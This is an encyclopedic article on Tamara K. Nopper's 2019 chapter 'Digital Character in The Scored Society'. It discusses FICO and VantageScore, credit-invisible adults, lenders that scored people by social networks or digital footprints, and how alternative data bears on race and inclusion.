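# Tamara K. Nopper's "Digital Character in 'The Scored Society'" (2019)

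## Credit scores and the book in which the chapter appeared

"Digital Character in 'The Scored Society': FICO, Social Networks, and Competing Measurements of Creditworthiness" is a book chapter by the sociologist Tamara K. Nopper. It appeared in June 2019 as chapter 7 (pages 170 to 187) of *Captivating Technology*, a collection on race and technology. Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton, edited the book for Duke University Press. Nopper examines how the FICO score, the dominant credit score in the United States, competes with newer measures that draw on social networks and other unconventional data. The newer measures assess what she calls "digital character", a digital profile from which others infer a person's reliability, morality and other traits. In a related talk at the research institute Data & Society, *Alternative Data, Credit Scoring, and Financial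 Freedom*, Nopper argued that companies such as FICO appeal to personal responsibility to justify watching consumers more closely. She said they present the extra data as a remedy for past discrimination and promote financial freedom at the expense of racial justice.

### How a credit score is made

US credit scores are based on files kept by three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders send the bureaus reports on the accounts each person holds, including the type of account, the date it opened, the limit, the balance and the payment record. The bureaus add bankruptcies, debts that have gone to collection agencies, and "inquiries", which are lenders' requests to see the file. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, explains in *What is a credit report?* that lenders need not report to every bureau. The three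 files on one person can therefore differ.

A scoring company then turns the file into a number. Its model builders take the files of many past borrowers, check who later fell seriously behind, and look for the combination of items that best separates those borrowers from the rest. The usual target, according to the CFPB researchers Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara (2015), in *Data Point*, is whether a person will become 90 or more days late on a debt within the next two years, relative to other borrowers. A standard method is logistic regression:

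ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of falling behind, each x is an item from the file, such as the number of late payments, and each b is a weight the model builder estimates from the past borrowers. The company rescales the result so that a higher number means a safer borrower.

Fair Isaac Corporation, now called FICO, began selling scoring systems to lenders in the 1950s and introduced its present score, which is based on credit bureau data, in 1989. The exact formula is a trade secret, but FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* gives the range, generally 300 to 850, and the approximate weights of five components.

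| Component | Weight | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Late payments (how recent, how severe, how frequent), bankruptcies, collections |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances, and the share of available credit in use |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the oldest and newest accounts, average age, time since last use |
| New credit | 10% | Recently opened accounts and recent applications |
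| Credit mix | 10% | Experience with different kinds of credit, such as cards and installment loans |

These weights are approximate, and how much any one item matters depends on the rest of the file. FICO calls a score from 670 to 739 "good" and anything below 580 "poor", though each lender sets its own cut-offs. The score is based almost entirely on what people have done with debt, and it leaves out income, savings, employment, address, race, sex, age and marital status.

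Insurers, landlords, and phone and utility companies may also consult credit reports, and so may employers if the applicant agrees. A missed card payment can therefore affect someone's search for an apartment. In *Mission Creep*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects that credit scores measure the likelihood of falling 90 days behind on a debt and were not designed for other purposes.

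### People without a score

To produce a score, FICO requires at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. Many adults do not meet these requirements. Some are "credit invisible", meaning they have no credit history with any of the three bureaus. Others are "credit unscorable", meaning their file is too thin or too old to score.

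Brevoort and colleagues made the first widely cited count of adults without a credit file and adults whose files had no score. Bureaus often hold fragments of one person's history as separate files, so subtracting the number of files from the number of adults would undercount people without one. Their sample of one file in 48 implied about 236 million files for 235 million adults. They therefore discarded files that lacked a birth year and files from December 2010 that had vanished by December 2014, assuming that most of the vanished files were fragments. Subtracting the remaining files from the census count of adults gave 26 million "credit invisible" adults in 2010. Another 19 million had files without a score.

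The two groups were disproportionately Black and Hispanic. About 15% of Black and Hispanic adults were credit invisible, compared with 9% of white and Asian adults. A further 13% of Black adults and 12% of Hispanic adults had unscored files, compared with 7% of white adults. The gap by income was even larger. Almost 30% of adults in low-income neighborhoods were credit invisible, compared with 4% in upper-income neighborhoods. Credit files do not record race, so the researchers inferred the rates by race from the racial makeup of census tracts.

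Brevoort and colleagues' count of credit invisibles was about double what it should have been, although they thought it was probably a little low. In June 2025 the CFPB published a correction by Kambara and Luce (2025), *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*. The original sample lacked files that contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, so the first study counted people with those files as having no credit record. The study also made a smaller error in the other direction by treating files that contained only inquiries as credit records.

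| | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit invisible | 25.9 million (11.0%) | 13.5 million (5.8%) | 7.0 million (2.7%) |
| File but no score | 19.4 million (8.3%) | 29.7 million (12.7%) | about 25 million (9.8%) |
| Total without a score | about 45 million | about 43 million | about 32 million |

The Federal Reserve still used the 2020 figures, 7 million and 25 million, in its *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) that October. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* has a headline that is right about invisibility but misleading about access to credit. The estimate of how many people had no score in 2010 hardly changed, but most of them turned out to have a credit file. The files missing from the first study consisted mainly of collections and closed accounts. A person with a debt in collection lacks a score for a different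 reason from someone who has never borrowed.

Kambara and Luce gave no new breakdown by race and left that to later work, so the racial percentages from 2015 still come from the faulty sample. The estimated racial gap in having a score is probably more reliable than the estimated gap in credit invisibility, because the correction mostly moved people between two categories, both without scores. But nobody can confirm this from the published totals.

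### Traditional and alternative data

The idea of scoring these people with other information was already familiar when the CFPB issued its *Request for Information Regarding Use of Alternative Data and Modeling Techniques* (2017). The agency cited the 26 million and 19 million people as an important gap in access to credit and asked what could fill it. It defined "traditional data" as data in the bureaus' core files (loan accounts, inquiries, and public records such as tax liens and bankruptcies) plus information applicants customarily supply, such as income or time at an address. It defined "alternative data" as all other data.

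The CFPB's examples of alternative data cover a very wide range. The first few are close to ordinary credit data: trends in loan repayment, payments for rent, phone service and utilities, and the cash moving through a checking account. Others are how often a person changes address, job or phone number, which schools the person attended, and how the person shops, browses or fills in a web form. The last is data about friends and associates, including connections on social media.

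Putting all this under one label makes it easy to use evidence about one kind of data to argue for another. A rent payment resembles a loan payment because the tenant owes a sum on a set date and either pays it or does not, whereas a list of friends records no obligation. Evidence that rent histories help lenders would therefore not support scoring people by their contacts.

The CFPB stayed neutral on alternative data. It thought the data might give millions of people access to mainstream credit, and might lower the price of credit for those who proved to be good risks while raising it for those who looked like worse ones. The dangers it listed included inaccurate data that consumers could not see or correct, discriminatory outcomes, and the chance that some data would "dampen social mobility".

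### "The scored society"

The phrase in Nopper's title comes from *The Scored Society* (2014), a law review article by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, then both law professors at the University of Maryland. They used it for a society in which public and private bodies mine data about people's activities, online and off, and turn it into scores that rank them. For example, employers ranked job candidates by their online activity, and officials scored released prisoners on their likelihood of reoffending. Citron and Pasquale used credit scoring, one of the few kinds of scoring that the law already regulated, as their case study.

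One of their cases is close to Nopper's subject. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, acted against a credit card provider that had cut customers' credit under an undisclosed behavioral model. The model penalized people for using their cards for things like marriage counseling, therapy or tire repairs. Customers who paid every bill on time could still lose credit because of what a purchase seemed to suggest about them.

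Citron and Pasquale found three faults in credit scoring, the first of which was opacity. Federal law let consumers inspect and dispute their files. From 2003, it also let them obtain their scores and up to four "key factors" behind them. But no company had to disclose how much any factor counted, so a borrower could not learn whether using 25% of a credit limit was worse than using 15%.

Citron and Pasquale also called credit scores arbitrary. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between bureaus. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because lenders do not all report to the same bureaus, and a sound formula could yield different scores from different files. The gap still matters to a borrower whose mortgage rate depends on which bureau the lender uses. The article's other main evidence is a single anecdote from a blog, about a homeowner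 who reportedly lost 40 points after asking who owned his mortgage.

The charge of disparate impact, meaning that a rule neutral on its face harms some groups more than others, is better supported. Allstate, an insurer, agreed to a multimillion-dollar settlement over a credit scoring procedure that plaintiffs said discriminated against about five million Black and Hispanic customers. However, a settlement is not a finding of fact, and this one concerned insurance. The stronger part of the argument is its account of how scoring can perpetuate discrimination. If discrimination leaves people less able to pay their bills, the model counts their late payments as neutral facts about reliability. A low score then makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely and appears to confirm the score. FICO responds to the charge of unfairness by saying that its scores do not consider race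 and that independent research has cleared them. Leaving race out of the formula does not prevent this cycle, because the payment record already reflects the effects of discrimination.

For remedies Citron and Pasquale borrowed from due process, the legal principle that people are owed notice and a hearing before an authority acts against them. They divided scoring into four stages and attached safeguards to each:

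- Any firm that gathers data on more than 2,000 people would have to let them inspect, correct and dispute it, and learn where it came from.
- The calculation would ideally be public. Where a trade secret deserved protection, a closed expert review would take the place of publication.
- People would receive notice when a firm passed their data or scores to someone else.
- Scoring systems used in sensitive settings such as employment, insurance and health care would need licenses and audits.

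The FTC would have access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, would test the systems for bias with hypothetical cases, and would publish assessments of their effects. Scoring systems would keep audit trails, permanent records of the inferences behind each score, so that people could challenge them. Consumers would also be able to test how different choices would affect their scores. Someone with a bill 30 days overdue could see whether letting it run to 60 days would lower their score by 5 points or 100, and decide whether a payday loan was worth it.

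The industry usually replies that people would game an open formula. Citron and Pasquale conceded that some indicators would lose predictive power once everyone knew about them, but thought the signals in a credit file would be hard to fake. They did not think Congress was inclined to act, and suggested starting with the FTC's existing powers.

These proposals would cover not only the bureaus but also any company that scores people from social media. But they mainly aim to make scoring better. Nopper's talk addressed an earlier step, the case for collecting more data, and an audit trail does not settle whether a lender should look at someone's friends.

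### *Captivating Technology*

The chapter appeared in Benjamin's *Captivating Technology* (2019), a collection about "carceral technoscience", meaning science and technology that carry policing and prison practices into other parts of life. It argues that tools such as electronic ankle monitors and predictive policing software have spread into hospitals, schools, banking, social services and shops, where they deepen racial hierarchies while appearing unbiased. The contributors also ask whether people can resist such tools or remake them for liberating ends.

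The book has fourteen chapters in three parts. Part I, "Carceral Techniques from Plantation to Prison", covers topics including the Tuskegee syphilis experiments, prison food and predictive policing. Part II, "Surveillance Systems from Facebook to Fast Fashion", is about surveillance in commerce and work. Part III, "Retooling Liberation from Abolitionists to Afrofuturists", covers anti-racist science and design and ends with conversations with the scholars Troy Duster and Dorothy Roberts.

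Nopper's chapter is the second of four in Part II. It follows Winifred Poster's chapter on racialized surveillance in the digital service economy and precedes Mitali Thakor's on the policing of child sexual exploitation and Madison Van Oort's ethnography of how retailers watch their workers. Only Thakor's chapter is about police work in the ordinary sense. Poster and Van Oort write about companies that monitor people in the course of business, as does Nopper in her chapter on lenders and social networks. Credit is also directly linked to the chapters on work, since employers may read applicants' credit reports.

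Credit scoring fits the book's thesis less closely in its origins. Duke University Press describes the volume as being about technologies "originally developed for policing and prisons", but credit scoring did not begin there. Shop and bank staff once judged borrowers' trustworthiness in person, and Fair Isaac sold banks and finance companies a statistical replacement for that judgment. If credit scoring is carceral, it is because it sorts people by inferred risk and restricts those who rank low, and that has to be shown from how lenders use the data.

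## What "digital character" means and how lenders infer it

Nopper defines digital character as "a digital profile assessed to make inferences regarding character". *Alternative Data and the Future of Credit Scoring* (Nopper 2020) quotes this definition from her chapter, along with the six things a lender tries to infer: "credibility, reliability, industriousness, responsibility, morality, and relationship choices". She applies the term to fintech lenders' mining of people's online traces and social media activity. These lenders are mostly online firms that use software to decide on loans.

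She doesn't define the six terms in that report, but their ordinary meanings are clear. Credibility is whether a lender can believe what applicants say about themselves, such as whether the job on the form matches the one on LinkedIn. Reliability is whether they consistently do what others expect of them. Industriousness is willingness to work, which a lender might look for in an employment history. Responsibility is care with money and obligations, such as saving instead of gambling. Morality is the broadest of the six and the least related to debt. The card issuer that cut people's credit after they paid for marriage counseling came close to judging it. Relationship choices are the people an applicant spends time with, online or offline.

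In this list, reliability and responsibility overlap, and relationship choices are more a kind of evidence about the other five traits than a trait themselves. The word "choices" also implies more control than people have, since nobody chooses their relatives and few people choose their coworkers.

Digital character is the kind of person a lender infers an applicant to be from conduct that may have nothing to do with debt. It differs from a repayment record, which covers what someone did with earlier debts. It also differs from a digital footprint, which Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, define as the information people leave simply by accessing or registering on a website. An order placed at three in the morning is part of a footprint, and it becomes part of someone's digital character when an analyst takes it as a sign of poor self-control.

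Reputation also differs from digital character, because people usually know their reputation and can work on it. Emily Rosamond's essay *All Data is Credit Data* (2016) draws this contrast. Airbnb hosts collect reviews openly and behave with the next one in mind, whereas fintech lenders search online behavior for signs that people do not know they are giving.

### Character before and after the credit score

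Lenders judged character long before they had data of this kind. An article in Perspectives on History (2017) about Josh Lauer's book *Creditworthy* describes how, in the early nineteenth century, white American men with a reputation for honesty and hard work could generally count on credit. An Austrian immigrant of the time reported that "every moral qualification of a merchant" raised his credit as much as his property did. Lenders could rely on reputation while they knew their borrowers. As the population grew and moved around, lenders dealt increasingly with strangers, and private agencies began to keep written records of who could be trusted.

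By the late 1800s these records sorted borrowers by moral character as well as financial standing, according to the historical summary in Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi's *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026). Lenders summed up the judgment as the "three Cs" of character, capital and capacity, or roughly whether borrowers were willing to repay, what they owned, and whether they earned enough. The formula is still around, and Lam's *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) lists five Cs, adding collateral and conditions.

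Lauer doubts that moral judgment disappeared when lenders adopted statistical scoring. The usual account is that scoring replaced character once lenders had standardized, computerized files, but he told Perspectives on History that "objective" numbers only "neutralize the explicit tone of moralizing", and that people still take a good score as a sign of honesty and industry. One of his examples is the personal finance adviser Suze Orman, who recommends checking a prospective partner's FICO score before sleeping with them.

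Lauer is probably right about how people treat the score, but they judge it morally only after it has been calculated. FICO calculates it from late payments and balances, and Orman then interprets it as a measure of virtue. With digital character, lenders look for virtue first and use it to predict repayment. In this respect they have returned to the older practice of judging character, though they now use a program instead of relying on a banker who knew the family.

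Some fintech companies said so openly. Rosamond took her title from Douglas Merrill, a former Google executive whose company ZestFinance used large amounts of data to help lenders judge borrowers. Merrill compared the method to how bankers once relied on personal meetings and instinct, and promised "really deep, rich understandings of you as a person". Another company, VisualDNA, scored people with a 10-to-15-minute personality quiz in which they chose between pictures, such as a family day out, a night of partying or a good book. In November 2014 the company invited visitors to its home page to "find your true character". By May 2015 it was asking them whether they thought they were agreeable or conscientious, and Rosamond wonders whether "character" had sounded too judgmental.

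Rosamond considers this "true character" a fiction with real effects. Like Citron and Pasquale, she notes that a bad rating can help cause the missed payments it predicts. Her evidence comes mostly from company websites and press interviews, which show what these firms claimed but are weak evidence of what their models did. She also treats creditworthiness as a property of individual users and mostly leaves out borrowers whom lenders judge by other people's conduct. Nopper covers these borrowers by including relationship choices.

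### From profile to loan decision

Nopper gives three American examples, all from a 2013 *Mother Jones* article. The fullest descriptions of scoring people by their social networks are of a fourth company, Lenddo, which lent in the Philippines, Colombia and Mexico.

| Lender | Data taken | What the lender inferred | Use in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendUp | Number of Facebook and Twitter friends, and how often the applicant interacts with them | Stability | A factor in the loan decision |
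| Neo | Number and quality of LinkedIn contacts | How quickly a laid-off borrower would find work | A factor in the loan decision |
| Moven | Twitter, Facebook and other social networking sites | Not stated | Part of the underwriting process |
| Lenddo | Friends, messages, browser history, Wi-Fi use, battery level | Trustworthiness | A score from 0 to 1,000 |

LendUp counted an applicant's friends and interactions, took an active social life as a sign of a stable life, and treated stability as a reason to lend. But social activity is a doubtful sign of stability, since someone with two jobs and no time for Facebook may be more stable than someone who posts all day.

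Lenddo went much further. Applicants agreed to let it scan their accounts on Facebook, Gmail, Twitter, LinkedIn and other services, and sometimes their phone activity. The resulting score was supposed to measure trustworthiness, according to a Harvard profile of the company. Having a friend who had defaulted on a Lenddo loan lowered an applicant's chances of getting a loan, the consumer technology site Techlicious reported. Lenddo's chief executive, Jeff Stewart, explained that people are "really good at knowing who is trustworthy and reliable in their community". Lenddo also asked each member to name a "Trusted Network" of at least three people, whose scores would suffer if the member failed to repay, according to Harvard.

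In the first of these uses, friends are evidence about the borrower, while in the second they are closer to guarantors, with a reason to press the borrower to pay. Harvard reports that Lenddo's default rates were better than the average for microfinance, but pressure from friends could also have produced that result, so it doesn't show that the company read character correctly. Stewart was still satisfied. In January 2015, The Christian Science Monitor's *Why your Facebook profile may be more important than your credit score* reported that Lenddo would stop lending and sell its algorithm to other financial institutions.

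On-time rent payments fall outside Nopper's concept of digital character. They are close to a repayment record, and Nopper describes social media data as going "beyond" payment histories of this kind. A lender could still conclude that a punctual tenant is a responsible person, but it doesn't need to judge the tenant's character to predict repayment.

Neo used LinkedIn contacts to estimate how soon someone would find a new job. Although the contacts are relationships on a social network, this estimate concerns the ability to repay, or "capacity" in the old vocabulary, and reveals little about character. If Neo had read the same contacts as a sign of industriousness, they would fit the definition of digital character exactly.

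A phone's operating system is harder to classify. An iPhone costs more than most Android phones, so a lender may treat it as a rough measure of income. Berg and colleagues suggest that it could also reflect character, because people who care about status may be more likely to buy one. Whether an item counts as digital character therefore depends on what the lender infers from it. This makes Nopper's term difficult to apply when a model predicts default risk directly from phone type and nobody names a trait. The term fits such a model only if the company or its critics interpret phone type as a sign of character.

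### Whether these profiles predict repayment

Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016), in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, worked out mathematically what a lender could learn from an applicant's friends. They used no data on real borrowers. In their model everyone has a true level of creditworthiness, which the lender observes with some error, and people tend to befriend others at a similar level. The lender's best estimate for an applicant with n friends can then be written as a weighted average:

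estimate = [(c + 1)·y₀ + y₁ + … + yₙ] / (c + 1 + n)

Here y₀ is the lender's information about the applicant, y₁ to yₙ are the same kind of information about each friend, and c is how precise that information is. The applicant's own data count c + 1 times as much as one friend's. With c = 1 and three friends, the applicant's data make up 40% of the estimate and the friends' data 60%. With c = 9, the applicant's share rises to 77%. Friends therefore matter most when the lender knows little about individuals, as with people who have no credit history.

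Wei and colleagues then let people react to being scored on their friends. Everyone now has a reason to turn away people who would lower their own score, so networks shrink and split into groups of similar people. In the model, people who become four times as selective end up with half as many friends. People with low creditworthiness even avoid one another, because each such friendship makes them look worse.

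Accuracy could rise or fall, because the lender sees fewer friends but each one resembles the applicant more. On average, scores become less accurate if individual data are poor (c of 1 or below). They become more accurate if individual data are precise enough and people do not care too much about their scores. This weakens the argument that social networks can help lenders score people with no credit file, because the reason for using network data is that individual data are poor.

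All of this depends on the assumption that creditworthy people befriend each other. Wei and colleagues note that casual ties carry little information and that many ties on general social networking sites are casual. They also found that scoring people by their networks can make the number of friends informative even if it wasn't before. The friend count LendUp used could in principle have become a better predictor because lenders were using it.

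Berg and colleagues' working paper of October 2018 studied digital footprints using 270,399 real customer purchases from an online furniture retailer in Germany between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each order was a small loan, on average about €318. The researchers counted a customer as having defaulted if three reminders failed and the shop passed the bill to a debt collector. They had ten footprint variables and, for 94% of the purchases, a credit bureau score. They interpreted some of the footprint variables as signs of income and others as signs of character or reputation.

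| Customers with a bureau score | Default rate | What the researchers took it to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94% | |
| Ordered from an iOS device | 1.07% | Income |
| Ordered from an Android device | 1.79% | Income |
| Came through an affiliate link, such as a price comparison site | 0.64% | Character |
| Came through a paid advertisement | 1.11% | Character |
| Ordered at night | 1.97% | Character |
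| Mistyped their email address | 5.09% | Reputation |

The researchers measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a model, given one customer who paid and one who defaulted, ranks the one who paid as safer. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model 100%. The bureau score alone reached 68.3%, the footprint alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. The footprint worked about as well for customers without a bureau score as for those with one. In the July 2018 version of the paper, its AUC on purchases not used to build the model was 68.8% for customers without a score and 68.3% for the others.

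These are solid results for a few variables that are easy to collect. The main limitation is that the loans were small and short-term. The shop had also refused credit to anyone with a predicted default rate above 10%, so the sample excludes the riskiest customers. But Berg and colleagues found that footprints forecast later changes in people's credit bureau scores, which is indirect evidence that footprints matter for ordinary loans too.

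The study provides much weaker evidence that digital footprints reveal character. The researchers did not measure customers' self-control or honesty, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate financial circumstances from personal qualities. A mistyped email address might indicate carelessness, but it might also indicate fraud, which accounted for 10 to 15% of defaults, or mean that the first reminder, sent by email, never arrived. A lender who wants only a prediction can ignore the difference, but it matters to the applicant, because being refused over an inferred lack of self-control is different from being refused over a low income.

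After the company introduced the footprint, about the same share of the shop's customers could buy on credit. Some with low bureau scores and good footprints gained access, while some with middling scores and poor footprints lost it.

### What lenders use now

Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a group that studies technology and inequality, called social media scores "pretty much a myth" in the United States in *Don't let the hype over "social media scores" distract you*. Facebook had barred developers from using its data to approve loans or set interest rates, and LinkedIn had a similar policy. Social networks did not want the legal duties of a credit bureau, and lenders risked liability if the scores led to discriminatory results. Rieke also wrote that social media data added very little where ordinary credit data existed. He thought the scores got too much attention, at the expense of real problems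 such as abusive debt collection and the shortage of safe short-term loans.

This is persuasive as an account of American lending. The bans would have blocked practices like those of LendUp and Neo in 2013, and Nopper names no American lender after that. The German results do not refute Rieke, since Berg and colleagues used no friendship or social network data. But his objection covers only part of Nopper's concept, which also includes other traces people leave online. In July 2018, Berg and colleagues listed two American companies, ZestFinance and Earnest, that had publicly said they used digital footprints in lending. Rieke also made an exception for companies abroad, where credit bureaus hold less information and the laws differ.

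By late 2024 the alternative data in American credit scoring was mostly financial. Lam wrote that some scoring models used bank account cash flow, rent and utility payments, employment history and property ownership, while digital footprints and grocery purchases might not be in use. Lam made this remark in passing, in a paper about removing bias from models, and did not survey lenders. Still, it is consistent with Rieke's view of where the industry was heading.

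Mwesigwa and colleagues found a different pattern in Kenya. Between February and November 2025, they studied four startups in Nairobi, along with banks and phone companies, and interviewed 30 people. The lenders' favorite source of data was text messages. Kenyans pay for much of daily life through the mobile money service M-Pesa, which sends an alert after every transaction, and loan apps with permission to read a phone's messages can reconstruct the owner's finances from these alerts. One startup, which the researchers call Moonshot, had collected over 500 million data points this way. Its technical chief spent four hours reading messages by hand to answer questions like "Do they bet? Do they save?"

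Moonshot's first model relied on cash flow and had a repayment rate of only about 20%. High earners did not mind small penalties and repaid when they felt like it. The company then used surveys and focus groups to understand borrowers' "psychology". Its technical chief gave Mwesigwa and colleagues the example of two people who could each afford to repay 20,000 shillings. If one person's past behavior suggests that they may not repay, that person gets a lower limit, which rises if the behavior improves. The old distinction between capacity and character therefore helps determine how much someone can borrow. Moonshot's approach to character is close to Nopper's definition, although it relies mainly on payments and phone use and very little on friend lists.

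Betting shows how uncertain these inferences are. Lenders generally treat it as a bad sign, but many young Kenyans bet, and some of the data scientists had seen the assumption fail. The Hustler Fund, a digital loan program the government launched in 2022, ignored betting in order to reach more people, and a civil rights group later put its default rate at 68.3%. That rate does not prove that betting predicts default, because the fund also left account turnover out of its scoring and gave borrowers less reason to repay by not reporting defaulters to the credit bureaus.

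Moonshot also looked for fraud by checking whether several people had used the same phone to apply for loans. Twenty applications from one phone in ten days, under four different numbers, would make most lenders suspicious. But as Mwesigwa and colleagues point out, rural and low-income Kenyans, whom these lenders say they want to include, commonly share phones.

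## Competing scores, race and the promise of inclusion

Nopper developed her argument about race and inclusion in several texts related to the chapter. She argues that FICO's rivals win customers by scoring people FICO leaves out, and that both FICO and its rivals present more data as a remedy for discrimination. But the new data reflects racial inequality in wealth, work and surveillance, so people scored with it can face new penalties. Inclusion may therefore benefit the companies more than the people they score.

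Her 2020 report covers the competition, and her Data & Society talk covers FICO's sales pitch. She discusses inequality and penalties in *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion*, a statement she submitted to the House Financial Services Committee at its invitation after a hearing on October 27, 2021. Data & Society's website dates the statement to February 2020, before the hearing. Another listing gives February 2022, which is more plausible.

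### VantageScore and the Credit Score Competition Act

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion founded VantageScore Solutions in 2006 to challenge FICO. According to market research that Nopper cites in her 2020 report, FICO scores still figured in over 90% of US lending decisions in 2018. VantageScore's website listed "Millions more scored" among the things that set its model apart.

The largest obstacle was in the mortgage market, where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, accepted only an old FICO model called Classic FICO. In 2017 Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Credit Score Competition Act, which would make the two companies create a process for considering other scores. Scott said that "more inclusive methodologies" could open homeownership to people without traditional credit. VantageScore's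 chief executive, Barrett Burns, welcomed the bill and said competition would improve "fairness, transparency, and inclusiveness". Nopper writes that such talk of inclusion may be more about competition between companies than about the racial wealth gap.

Nopper is right that VantageScore had a commercial interest in the bill, but the NAACP and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which didn't sell credit scores, also supported it. And we can't tell from a company's motive whether borrowers benefit.

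Congress passed the measure in 2018 as part of a larger banking law. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved two newer models in 2022, but putting them into use took years. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) and Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026), lenders now have two options, with a third to come.

| Score | Status at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, late 2026 |
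|---|---|
| Classic FICO | Accepted, and the only score Fannie Mae allows for loans that staff assess by hand |
| VantageScore 4.0 | Accepted from all approved lenders since September 9, 2026, after a limited rollout that began in April |
| FICO 10T | Approved in 2022 but not yet accepted |

The trade journalist Liezel Once (2026) reports in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* that the first FICO 10T loans are due in December 2027 and general use in September 2028. Lenders would then choose between the two newer models. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, links the same timeline to the retirement of Classic FICO, though in October FHFA had not set a date for that.

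Officials still use the language of 2017 to describe the change. In HUD's April 2026 announcement, *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said the new models were "helping millions of Americans who responsibly pay rent qualify for mortgages". Both models can use rent payments, but only if landlords report them. In 2017 FICO estimated that rent made up less than 1% of the data the bureaus received. Unless reporting has grown greatly since then, most tenants will gain little from a model that can use rent data.

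VantageScore says its model scores 33 million more people than traditional models. About 24 million of them have dormant files, according to figures in Liezel Once's *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (2026), so most of the claimed gain comes from looser rules about old credit accounts, not new kinds of data. The 33 million figure also calls for caution because the CFPB counted only about 25 million adults in 2020 who had a file but no score. The two counts must differ in definition or method.

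### Whether competition has helped borrowers

VantageScore spread quickly once lenders could use it. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that it appeared on 37% of the conventional applications that lenders created in Fannie Mae's underwriting software in September 2026. Equifax has promised to keep its VantageScore price at $1 through 2027, according to Informative Research's *FHFA Opens VantageScore to All Lenders, Eyes Bi-Merge*, while FICO charges $10 to lenders and brokers in its preferred program. But brokers reported in January that pulling a borrower's reports from all three bureaus cost more than $200, so a cheaper score reduces the total only slightly.

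Borrowers can save much more on the loan itself. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees that depend partly on the borrower's credit score, and since October 1 they have applied the same fee schedule to both scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, which was high enough to qualify them for lower fees. Rocket Mortgage reported average savings of $1,600 at closing, counting only borrowers who saved money with VantageScore. But Ali Ault, a loan originator, told Mortgage Professional America that people with long credit records, including her, would score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO.

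Lenders may choose the score for each loan, so they can pick whichever gives the borrower the lower fee. The lower fee doesn't show that VantageScore found a good borrower whom FICO had missed, because the borrowers with a 642 already had a FICO score. They were not the excluded people for whom Scott had called for new scoring methods. None of these figures measure how many Black or Hispanic applicants got a mortgage that a lender would once have refused them.

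The evidence that the companies gain is also mixed. The three bureaus own VantageScore, and lenders that use it must request it from all three, which fits Nopper's suspicion that the bureaus profit from inclusion. Yet when Pulte opened the market in September, the bureaus' shares fell by roughly 5% to 9% and FICO's by about 20%. He had also said he might let lenders buy reports from two bureaus instead of three. Investors evidently did not expect the changes together to enrich the bureaus.

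### Discrimination as a selling point

FICO presented its score as an answer to discrimination long before VantageScore existed. Nopper gives this history in an interview with Maurice Weeks, *The Corporations Grading Your Every Financial Move with Tamara K. Nopper*. By the 1970s, civil rights campaigners were fighting lenders that avoided Black neighborhoods and denied credit to women. FICO promoted its score as a scientific replacement for the loan officer's judgment, and Nopper says it has made that claim more forcefully as competitors have appeared. She compares this to the marketing of software for predictive policing and criminal sentencing, whose sellers also promise to remove bias by relying on data. This comparison is her clearest link between credit scoring and the carceral theme of Benjamin's book.

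In her Data & Society talk, Nopper found two themes in the pitch for alternative data, personal responsibility and a remedy for past discrimination. The themes support each other. If a low score reflects how someone behaves, the natural remedy is to let that person show more good behavior, and the discussion no longer covers wages, rents and lending practices. Nopper told Weeks that alternative data has since become a selling point throughout the industry, and FICO has added some of its own. Its FICO XD product scores people without a credit history partly on their phone and cable payments.

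There is a good case for using at least some of this data. A lender that sees no score usually assumes high risk and refuses the applicant, as Nopper notes in both the 2020 report and the House submission. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, says this confuses having no record with having a bad one, and cites research showing that many unscored people are very likely to repay. Ten years of on-time rent payments, for example, are evidence of reliability that a file of loans and cards leaves out. The companies are right that scoring excludes people who would repay, but whether their remedy works depends on which data they add and whether people have a choice.

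### Inequality in the new data

In testimony to a House task force, *Examining the Use of Alternative Data in Underwriting and Credit Scoring*, Chi Chi Wu (2019), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, distinguished financial data, such as rent and bank transactions, from non-financial data, such as social media profiles and browsing history.

| Data | Wu's assessment | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
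| Bank transactions | Promising | They show income, spending and recovery from a setback, but 14 million consumers had no account |
| Rent | Promising | Rent is a regular obligation, but tenants may lawfully withhold it over poor conditions |
| Gas and electricity bills | Harmful without consent, useful with it | Many low-income customers pay late |
| Education and occupation | Troubling | About 36% of white adults and 23% of Black adults had a bachelor's degree |
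| Friends and family | Serious concerns | Most people's friends and relatives share their race and class |

Nopper goes further than Wu, arguing that paying any bill on time depends on wealth, employment and wages, and on the racial politics of the labor market. In the interview she adds that lenders often charge Black borrowers higher rates, leaving them less money for repayment, and that people without family wealth have nobody to help them pay in a bad month. She also says that Black people have historically had the least privacy, so a demand for more data does not affect everyone equally.

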